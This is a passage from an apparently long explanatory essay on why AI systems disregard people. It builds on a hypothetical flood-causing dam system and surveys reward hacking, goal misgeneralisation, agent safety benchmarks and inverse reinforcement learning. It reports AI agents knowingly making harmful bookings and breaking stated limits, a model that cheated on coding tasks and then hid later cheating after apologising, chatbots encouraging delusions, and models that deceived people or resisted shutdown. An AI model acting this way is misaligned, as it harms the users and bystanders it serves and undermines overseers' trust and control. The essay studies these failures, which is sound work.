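A company can include people in the reward and still get a system that disregards them. Suppose the company deducts points for every person that a motion sensor at the campsite registers during a flood. The system could avoid the penalty by holding back the water or by cutting power to the sensor. The sensor reading is a proxy, something measurable that the designers use in the reward in place of what they want. Amodei and colleagues call exploiting a proxy this way reward hacking. In their example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The designers already included people in the specification, so they need to find a better measure.

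A proxy can also be a step on the way to the intended result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay in an intermediate state or go on to its final goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function also gives a little for the intermediate state, the agent earns more on average by staying there. In the paper's example, this happens even though staying earns an average of only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. The dam company might make the same error by rewarding a full reservoir, because stored water can produce electricity later. The system would then keep the reservoir full, leaving no room for storm water, and the town would flood.

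In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be right. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else nothing, as the designers intended. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

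Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training and was probably easier to learn. They also considered whether it had learned to head for the wall, but further tests suggested that moving right was the better explanation.

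The network did pick up many coins on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the small difference may reflect only greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. So a system can serve an intended purpose more than half the time even if its behaviour doesn't depend much on that purpose, and a dam system might spare campers on most evenings in the same way.

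The reward was already precise, so refining it further would not have helped, but more varied training did. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. The dam company in the earlier example penalised floods but simulated only winter days, so it would need to add some summer days.

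These networks were small and trained on only one game. The experiment showed that a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in current language models.

### Agents and the people their instructions do not mention

Companies now use language models as agents that read email, fill in forms and make bookings for a user. Such an agent can complete its task and hurt someone in the process. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and warns that users may not notice the harm, because the task appears to have gone well.

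*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests omission most directly. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to deal with a colleague's email and reply when it's done. The email asks for a spa session for Mei. According to one page, the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. No page points out the conflict, and the user doesn't mention Mei's health, but the spa also offers a safe alternative. The researchers wrote 150 such conflicts, involving things such as allergies, medicines and children, and built 600 tasks from them. The spa's log records what the agent booked, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

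Across ten configurations of six general-purpose models, from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, agents made the harmful booking in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of runs. They completed at least 91.8 per cent of matching tasks in which the booking was safe, so they could do the work and weren't refusing at random. Zhou and colleagues then added one sentence to the user's instruction, stating Mei's condition, the advice and the temperature of the tub. Harmful bookings fell to between 1.1 and 22.0 per cent of runs, a drop of 16 to 81 percentage points depending on the configuration.

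The wording and position of the sentence made a large difference. These are the rates of harmful bookings for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with and without written reasoning before it acts:

| What the agent received | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The facts on separate pages | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| The same, plus a general instruction to check the screen for anything unsafe | 55.5% | 28.3% |
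| The same, plus the danger stated in the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| The same, plus the danger quoted from the colleague in the user's instruction | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| The same, plus the danger stated by the user in the instruction | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The general instruction reduced harm by about 22 points in each case, much less than the user's statement of the danger did. But besides mentioning Mei, that statement puts the two facts side by side, so the agent no longer has to connect them, and it may suggest that the user is worried. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of simply adding people to an instruction.

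Zhou and colleagues also replaced some of the safety limits with budget limits, such as a rule against booking any tour above £250. When the limit appeared only on the screen, DeepSeek broke the budget limits in 100 per cent of runs without reasoning and 92.6 per cent with it. It broke the corresponding safety limits in 82.3 per cent of runs without reasoning and 52.6 per cent with it. The agent often broke limits it had read on screen whether or not anyone could get hurt, and did so less often when someone could. This counts against treating the harmful bookings as evidence of a special indifference to people.

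In other runs, the fact about the person was in an email that the agent did not need to open. DeepSeek never opened it in runs without reasoning and opened it in 6 per cent of runs with reasoning, and over 90 per cent of runs ended in the harmful booking. The agent stopped in eight of the nine runs in which it opened the email, so its disinterest led to harmful bookings that it would usually have avoided had it looked.

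Ignorance does not fully explain the harmful bookings either. Among the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues checked, the agent stated the conflict in writing before confirming the booking in between 50 and 87 per cent of the harmful runs. When the researchers showed DeepSeek's reasoning versions the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" for at least 90 per cent of the harmful tasks. Zhou and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what drives an action. Still, in the runs where the agent stated the conflict, its reasoning included the fact about the person and it confirmed the booking anyway.

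The extra sentence barely affected two smaller models trained specifically to operate computers. One model's rate of harmful bookings fell from 82.2 to 71.6 per cent, and the other's showed no clear change. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the harmful booking in at most 3.6 per cent of runs even without the sentence, though some achieved this partly by doing less. GPT-6.1-sol completed 24.2 per cent of the safe tasks at high effort and 83.6 per cent at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5 never made the harmful booking and completed 78.4 per cent of the safe tasks. So leaving people out of the instructions leads to different degrees of disregard in different models, as one would expect if training supplies part of the specification.

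In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. No model avoided animal exploitation more often than the 65 per cent expected from choosing at random. The researchers had written the harmful option to fit the request best, so these rates partly reflect models trying to give users what they asked for. They also tested a sentence in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that named a value instead of a danger, describing a company that favours trips good for people, animals and places. With this sentence, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, averaging 48. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from models following any added instruction.

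Omission can't explain a model's disregard for people when the prompt states the harm. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a target, such as a higher crop yield, and two options, one of which met the target but caused, say, minor injuries to farm workers. GPT-4o chose the harmless option 44 per cent of the time, GPT-5 about 88 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 about 96 per cent. Sonnet was almost as protective of cheap furniture, and met its target in only 13 per cent of cases when only furniture was at risk. The models generally agreed with human judges about which options were harmful. But a prompt that stressed the importance of the target cut some models' rates of harmless choices by more than ten percentage points, so a prompt's wording can make a model give people less weight as well as more.

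Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured this kind of trade-off in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, which gave each goal a number G and each harm a number H. They then paired goals with harms and asked the model whether it would do the harm to preserve the goal. Its preference for doing so, on a logarithmic scale, was roughly

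α + β_G·G + β_H·H,

where α, β_G and β_H are constants fitted to the data. This sum explained over half the variation in pairs left out of the fitting. A model completely indifferent to the harms would have β_H = 0, but this one leaned towards refusal as the harm became more severe and towards harm as the goal became more important. Telling such a model who would get hurt adds nothing it doesn't already know. Its choice changes only if the harm comes to count for more or the goal for less.

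## Whether a specification failure is an alternative to a goal

The investigator who blames the company might call the flood merely a failure to specify. Both investigators accept that the company never mentioned the campers, but they disagree about "merely", which implies that there is no goal left to find once we know about the omission.

### Two questions about one flood

Suppose the system released the water because it was maximising electricity. It may have done so at the campers' expense because its reward counted only electricity. That would explain how the system came to maximise electricity, so it can't be a reason to deny that it was doing so.

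The order of events supports this. The developers wrote the reward months before the flood, so it could affect the turbines that evening only through what the system had learned in training, which may well be a goal. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her only for winning may grow up not caring what happens to her opponents, and tracing that to her parents' praise doesn't make her care.

"Merely" can also be a claim about blame. The company may be entirely responsible for the flood, but we can't infer from that what the system was pursuing. Or it can be a claim that better wording would have prevented the flood, which is more plausible if the omission was in a prompt. A language model that does whatever its prompt asks may pursue electricity regardless of the harm today and something harmless tomorrow. Its stable tendency is to follow prompts closely, and whether it takes people into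 account depends on what the prompt includes. It would be misleading to say that such a model has a lasting goal of producing electricity, but it does lack a lasting concern for campers that could make up for a bad prompt.

### Mistakes

The two explanations do compete if the system would have spared the campers had it understood the situation. Suppose an operator types "Clear the lower river before dark", wanting the system to sound the sirens and get people out. The system takes this as an order to flush out driftwood and releases a large volume of water. The ambiguous wording then explains the flood without assuming that the system's goal gave no weight to people.

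A flood can also happen because the system is confused, even when the specification is adequate, and then neither investigator is right. For example, the company might have told the system to hold back water whenever the campsite was occupied, but the system read the booking calendar for a different site.

The distinction between misalignment and a mistake separates these cases from the ones that worry researchers most. The flood was misalignment if the system knew the company wouldn't want it and released the water anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't know.

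This is hard to apply when a system shows knowledge at one time and not at another. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions. When asked about this behaviour in the abstract, language models readily answer that it is harmful and unethical. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ChatGPT might have done it anyway because it had trouble accessing that knowledge six hours into a conversation, or because it was pursuing something other than the user's good. The behaviour would be a mistake in the first case and misalignment in the second, and a model could answer the abstract question correctly in either case.

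A system's response to correction can be more informative. The same page cites a user's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places harder to spot. Ignorance of the user's wishes doesn't explain cheating that continues after the user has objected. But models learn to produce apologies, so the apology is poor evidence that the objection had any lasting effect on the model's behaviour.

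A mistake can also result from indifference. An indifferent dam system that nobody can switch off has no reason to open the booking calendar, so it may flood the campsite without knowing that anyone is there. This is a mistake by the definition above, yet telling the system about the campers would have changed nothing. To find out whether ignorance was the cause, investigators have to ask what the system would have done if it had known. The spa experiment by Zhou and colleagues offers such a comparison, since the agent usually stopped when it did open the email about the person's health.

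### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Long before ChatGPT, researchers were arguing about the difference between understanding people's wishes and acting on them. Some imagined a machine that receives a badly worded goal and carries it out with disastrous results. Richard Loosemore objected that a machine that obtuse could not be that dangerous. He argued that if it couldn't tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip, it would misunderstand too much else about the world to become powerful. This suggests that the makers of a dangerous machine could simply tell it to do what they meant, because it would be intelligent enough to know what that was.

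Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in 2013 in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". His argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could work out what its makers meant, probably better than they could themselves.
2. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on how it chooses its actions, which goes back to the program its makers wrote at the start.
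3. They have to write that program before the superintelligence exists to help them, when they understand their own wishes only imperfectly.
4. They could include an instruction to adopt the right goals later, but the early machine would need some way to recognise the right goals. If the criteria they give it are slightly wrong, it will adopt something else.
5. So a machine could understand its makers perfectly and continue to pursue the goal they gave it by accident.

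Bensinger accepts that a machine built to act on its makers' real intentions would be safe. He denies that this is a shortcut, because building such a machine is the original problem.

In this argument, the failure to specify and the goal are two stages of one explanation. Because the makers poorly understand what they want, they give the machine a goal that leads to the disaster. The machine doesn't need to misunderstand anything. The argument depends on the assumption that the makers write down a goal and the machine adopts exactly what they wrote, which isn't how developers produce today's language models.

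### Barnett's challenge and MIRI's reply

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should be more optimistic because GPT-4 could discuss right and wrong sensibly. He distinguishes an AI that understands human values from one that cares about them, and describes an achievement between the two, in which developers have a function that rates how good any outcome is, in a form they can inspect and use. Barnett calls the problem of obtaining this function "value identification". An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie or stay silent.

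Barnett claims progress only on value identification, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it did what he meant instead of what he literally said. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett says he doesn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically on such a task.

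MIRI's researchers replied that getting an AI to understand human values had never been the hard part. Much of the disagreement concerned *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay in which Yudkowsky describes a wish to get one's mother out of a building. The wish mentions only her distance from the building, so a device could grant it in ways that kill her. In a note he added later, Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He writes that the essay is about the complexity of those values, which matters because developers have to get something that complicated into what an AI wants. Soares likewise remembers people arguing that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care.

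One reason to think caring is harder is that the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects wrong goals. If the dam system misjudges how water flows, it loses electricity, so training it to produce electricity also improves its knowledge of water. If it gives no weight to campers, it may produce just as much electricity as a system that does. Developers can correct this by penalising floods, and much of post-training works this way. But a penalty doesn't correct the system in situations the developers leave out, like the summer days in the earlier example.

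Barnett's function would still be useful. The company could require a separate language model to approve each release of water before the gates open. That might protect the campers even if the dam system gave them no weight. This would be less safe if the dam system could describe the release in whatever way was most likely to win approval, because the dam system's own goal would then matter again.

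The two sides were partly discussing different claims, and Barnett later admitted that his careless wording had contributed to this. He restated his main point as a claim about behavior, that language models usually follow instructions as their users intended. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. The wider disagreement has continued. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer.

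If Barnett is right about conduct, "merely a failure to specify" is a less convincing explanation when a capable model does disregard people. The managers of a dam with a float valve know that the valve can't take account of anything they leave out. A language model can usually work out that nobody wants campers to drown, and Barnett expects it to act accordingly. If it notices the campers and floods them anyway, investigators have to look beyond the missing instruction to what the model was confused about or what training had made it pursue. Some agents in the spa experiment did act despite recognizing a danger, writing it down and then confirming the booking.

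### Goals that nobody specified

*Orthogonality* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's current position as the view that training most easily produces preferences that are "complex, weird, and unintended". This position doesn't depend on anyone wording a goal badly. They usually compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for most of prehistory people did so quite well. But the drives it produced were only loosely connected to passing on genes, and people with those drives later invented contraception.

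On this view, a model can be helpful in ordinary conversations because its drives happen to favour helpfulness there. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that ChatGPT might have been pursuing one particular kind of user satisfaction, or a certain upbeat rhythm in its replies. They think a mixture of factors too peculiar to guess is more likely, but admit that nobody knows. A theory that allows for drives nobody can guess is hard to test on any single case.

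The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the drives will be so strange. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he points out that language models learn what words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean while learning to predict text, before developers train them to be helpful. Evolution couldn't aim people's desires at genetic fitness in this way, because people had no concept of it until recently. Carlsmith accepts that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks having it early makes it more likely to shape what the model pursues. He also objects to counting every incident of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

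Carlsmith, who wrote this shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, still thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look alien if we understood them. But in his view, models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. An ordinary motive of this kind would be enough to explain disregard for campers. A system could flood them because it was strongly inclined to finish its assigned work and only weakly inclined to avoid harm.

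### Why a reward is not a description of a goal

Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about power-seeking with his colleagues, made a more basic point in his 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target". Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, whether or not the system detects the reward, represents it or wants it. So we can't assume that a trained system is trying to get reward, or that its goal matches the scoring formula.

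In the dam simulation, for instance, the system might open the gates one afternoon when the price of electricity is high. The day's total is good, so training strengthens the connection between high prices and open gates. After thousands of simulated days, the system may have many such connections, none of which refers to the daily total. A system that learned how its own training worked might come to pursue the reward itself. That possibility is consistent with Turner's argument, but this pursuit would be another product of training, and investigators would need evidence for it.

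The phrase "failure to specify" is ambiguous. Developers can fail to express what they want in the reward, and they can also fail to produce a system that pursues what the reward expresses. To specify something is to describe it to someone who can then act on the description. That fits a prompt, which a language model reads, much better than a reward, which changes the system without giving it a description.

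Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two failures in a formula. They use "bias" for the part of a system's error that is the same every time, and divide it as follows:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec

Bias_spec is how far the training objective departs from the one the developers intended. Bias_mesa is how far the system's average behaviour departs from the training objective.

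Suppose the company would want no water released into the river when people are camping, but the reward favours releasing 100 units. Bias_spec is then 100. If the system learned some caution from safety manuals and releases 20 units on average, Bias_mesa is −80 and the total bias is 20. The specification error was large, but the learned caution offset most of it. In the CoinRun experiment, the reward was correct, so Bias_spec was zero and all the systematic error came from what the network had learned.

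If "failure to specify" means only Bias_spec, the company can check for it by reading the reward formula, but the formula won't show what the system learned. If the phrase covers both terms, it includes every way training can produce the wrong goal, so it can't be an alternative to the claim that the system has such a goal.

### The possibility that there is no stable goal

Perhaps neither investigator should be looking for a goal. The system might behave so inconsistently that the flood resulted from chance variation in its choices. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure how much of the error in AI systems is of this kind. They give the same model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

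Error = Bias² + Variance

Variance measures how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right amount of water to release is 10 units:

| What the system releases | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
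|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every time | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 30 units, equally often | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 20 units, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |

If the right amount of water to release is 10 units, a system that always releases 20 might have a goal that favours too much water. A system that releases 0 or 20 at random is also off by 10 each time, but it shows no sign of steering towards a wrong result.

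In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally ran each task at least 30 times.

The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Models may reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same science question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably less consistent.

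In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were less consistent or about as consistent as those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

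They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Specification remains just as important. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were sound, but they worry that if a more capable model had a badly chosen objective, Bias_spec would come to dominate its error. Averaging many attempts reduced the variance, but it is of little use when an action, such as causing a flood, can't be undone.

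Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusions. A rock, for example, is perfectly coherent by this measure. The blogger RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a model could count as highly incoherent because its error, though tiny, was almost entirely variance, and that this would be no reason to expect it to be harmless.

Scoring each run as harmful or not makes any rare harm look incoherent. In the dam example, an evening scores 1 if the system floods the campsite and 0 if it doesn't. If it floods the campsite in one run out of ten, the average error is 0.1, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. Every flood could still come from a goal that gives campers no weight, for instance if the system's planning found the profitable release in only one run out of ten.

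RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smaller models in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the route to it, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for a different point. Consistent error is therefore not enough to show misalignment, since a system that always reads the wrong booking calendar will also make the same mistake every evening.

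*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the finding about long reasoning may arise because a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. The inconsistency would then come from the questions, and comparing long and short attempts at the same question wouldn't rule this out. A further post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

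In a reply to RobertM, the research team accepted some of the criticism. They said they had measured how consistent errors were across repeated attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In their current summary, they describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

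The investigators at the dam have only one flood, so they can't calculate a variance. They could recreate the evening in a simulator and run it 30 times. If the system flooded the campsite every time, they could largely rule out chance, but a stable goal, a fixed habit and a persistent misreading of the instructions would all remain possible.

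## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a system wants

Rerunning the evening of the flood thirty times would show how reliably the system releases the water. To find out why, the investigators would do better to change the conditions. They could disconnect a turbine, or fill the campsite and empty it again, and infer from the system's choices what it was pursuing. Researchers have studied this kind of inference for over 25 years, and some of their results concern its limits.

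### Working back from choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The reward function here is a score that the observed agent's own choices maximise, so it stands in for the agent's goal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses self-driving cars as an example. To write a reward function for good driving by hand, developers would have to list everything that matters, such as stopping at red lights and avoiding pedestrians, and decide how much each item counts. Instead, they can record people driving and look for a reward function that would explain their driving. When the observed agent is an AI, the score its choices maximise need not match the one its developers used in training.

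In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour, with an action for every situation. Let R list the reward for each situation, and let γ again set how much later rewards count. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every available action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

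The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards if it follows π. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of reaching each situation next, after following π or taking action *a*. The condition therefore means that the agent could never expect a higher total by swapping its action for another.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for every policy, so the condition always holds. It also holds for any constant reward. If every outcome is worth 5 points, the dam system loses nothing by flooding the campsite, sparing it or moving the gates at random. So whatever the investigators observe, they can't rule out that the system is indifferent to everything, including electricity.

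### What well-chosen tests can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that better experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. They call the second kind "representational", and it includes the constant reward and changes of scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The dam system would act the same if it counted electricity in kilowatt-hours, or if it received ten extra points every evening whatever it did.

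The removable kind of ambiguity, called "experimental", arises when the agent's behaviour so far would be optimal under two rewards that really differ. An observer who can choose the environment, like a psychologist rearranging a mouse's maze, can look for one in which the two rewards favour different actions.

Take the three goals that would have earned the dam system the same reward in training. Suppose there isn't enough water to run every turbine, and the investigators tamper with one of them:

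| Goal | The turbine is disconnected from the grid | The turbine's meter is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Generate electricity | Sends the water elsewhere | Has no reason to avoid it |
| Move water through the turbines | Has no reason to avoid it | Has no reason to avoid it |
| Push up the meter reading | Sends the water elsewhere | Sends the water elsewhere |

If the system reliably avoids the disconnected turbine but keeps using the one with the stuck meter, electricity is the only one of these goals that explains both choices.

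Tests can also measure how much weight the system gives to campers. Suppose it counts a flooded campsite as a loss of *w* megawatt-hours, so it releases the water only when doing so gains more than *w*. If the investigators know that *w* is between 0 and 1,024, they can start with a gain of 512. If the system floods the campsite, *w* is at most 512, and they try 256 next. Each trial halves the range, and ten trials narrow it to 1 MWh. Amin and Singh prove that a similarly small (logarithmic) number of experiments is enough in general, if the observer can create any environment from a fixed set of situations and actions. If the observer must choose from a limited list of environments, picking the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

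Complete indifference is harder to establish. If *w* is zero, the ten trials show only that it is below 1 MWh. The investigators could add a trial in which flooding the campsite gains nothing. A system that gave campers any positive weight would spare them, so a flood would rule out a positive weight. But an indifferent system might spare them too, because it has no reason to prefer either option, which is the constant reward problem confined to a single choice.

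A reward function may mention people without giving them any weight. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a change called potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be any function of the situation, so suppose it is 50 when people are at the campsite and 0 otherwise. The system then gains almost 50 points when campers arrive, loses a little for each period they stay, and loses 50 when they leave or drown. With discounting, these amounts add up to the same total whatever the system does, so it ranks its policies exactly as it did before, even though the new reward appears to show concern for the campers.

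Amin and Singh's positive result assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward in every environment. Their definition of success requires a method to find the reward, up to a change of scale, unless the reward is constant, in which case any answer counts. This exception is hard to avoid, because an agent with a constant reward could happen to behave just like one that wants electricity. So the investigators can use the tests to learn which goal the system has if it has one and pursues it perfectly. They can't use them to learn whether it has a goal at all, since the same method would attribute to a float valve the goal of keeping water below a certain mark.

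### The same behaviour from opposite goals

People often fail to do what would best serve their goals, and so do AI systems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming the agent is rational. They wrote about human preferences, but their proofs don't depend on the agent being human.

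They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π.

Many pairs do. On the evening of the flood, suppose the dam system could hold the water back and generate nothing, release half of it for 50 MWh or release all of it for 100 MWh. It released all of it. Here are three explanations:

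| Explanation | Value of holding, half and full release | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A rational planner that wants electricity | 0, 50, 100 | Takes the highest value |
| An anti-rational planner that wants as little electricity as possible | 0, −50, −100 | Takes the lowest value |
| A fixed rule with no reward | 0, 0, 0 | Looks up the situation in a list and does what it finds there |

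The investigators might test the system on another evening, when a fault means a full release generates nothing and a half release still generates 50 MWh. The rational planner switches to a half release. So does the anti-rational one, because −50 is now the lowest value. A list with an entry for every situation would also pass this test, though a simple rule such as "open the gates fully at peak demand" would fail it. More tests can't distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation the investigators could create.

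It is natural to reply that the rational planner is the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action, so further observation has nothing to add.
2. Any reward function at all is compatible with the policy, because some planner ignores its reward and follows π regardless.
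3. Suppose the observer therefore prefers the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
4. Every compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. The fixed rule is just the policy with a reward of zero attached. It is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The same is true of a planner that gets 1 point for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
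6. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one.
7. The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably more complicated than the fixed rule.

The first six steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could contrive a language in which the true pair was the shortest. The seventh is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail an accurate account of human irrationality needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such facts.

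The conjecture may be false of a dam system, whose planner and reward could both be simple. Even then, the true explanation would only be as simple as the wrong ones, and the observer would still need a reason other than simplicity to choose it.

The choice between explanations can matter even though they all predict the same behaviour today. Suppose the company replaces the system's planner with a better one and keeps its reward. The dam produces more electricity if the old planner was rational, but the new planner shuts the turbines down if the old one was anti-rational. The danger is similar when an AI tries to help a person by inferring what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that without further assumptions, whatever the AI does could fall short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

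In practice, nobody would take the anti-rational dam seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, which shows that they share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely.

A less extreme kind of irrationality could mislead the investigators. Suppose the system gives campers great weight, but its planner looks only two minutes ahead, and the water takes five minutes to reach the campsite. It would release the water on every profitable evening, just as an indifferent system that looks further ahead would. If the investigators moved the campsite close to the dam in their simulator, the short-sighted system would start holding the water back. This test works only because they have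 assumed that the planner is rational apart from a limit on how far ahead it looks. Earlier researchers made similar assumptions to infer people's biases and preferences together.

### A system that believes the valley is empty

A system could also be rational and care about people, but be wrong about where they are. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the planner's faults, but it helps to separate them here. Suppose the system thinks there is a probability *q* that someone is at the campsite, and it again counts a flooded campsite as a loss of *w*. It gives up the release if the expected loss is greater than the gain, so with 100 MWh at stake, a flood shows only that

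q × w ≤ 100.

If the system gives campers a weight of 10,000 MWh but thinks there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that anyone is there, the expected loss is 50 MWh, so it releases the water. It also releases the water if it is certain that the campsite is full but gives the campers a weight of only 50 MWh, because the expected loss is the same. If it gives them no weight, it releases the water whatever it believes. We can therefore infer from the flood only an upper limit on the probability multiplied by the weight, not a limit on either one alone.

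The investigators could show the system clear footage of tents and people. A system with a weight of 10,000 MWh would hold the water back once it estimated the chance of someone being there at above 1 per cent, while the indifferent system would still release it.

The test depends on the system believing what it sees, so results from simulations are hard to interpret. If the system recognises that it is in a simulator, it may correctly conclude that the tents are empty and nobody can drown. Causing a flood would then be weak evidence of what it would do to real people, just as behaving well under observation is weak evidence.

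### Assumptions that are nearly right

The investigators must assume something about the planner, so they might settle for an assumption that is approximately true. Skalse and Abate studied what happens when an observer's model of how goals produce behaviour is slightly wrong. They considered the models researchers use most often, including one in which the agent is "noisily" rational, meaning it is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best. In that model, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(βD), where D is how much better the first option is and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better one.

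If this model is exactly right, how often the agent makes a mistake shows how much reward it loses by making it, and the observer can use this to recover a reward that ranks every policy correctly. But Skalse and Abate conclude that a very small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

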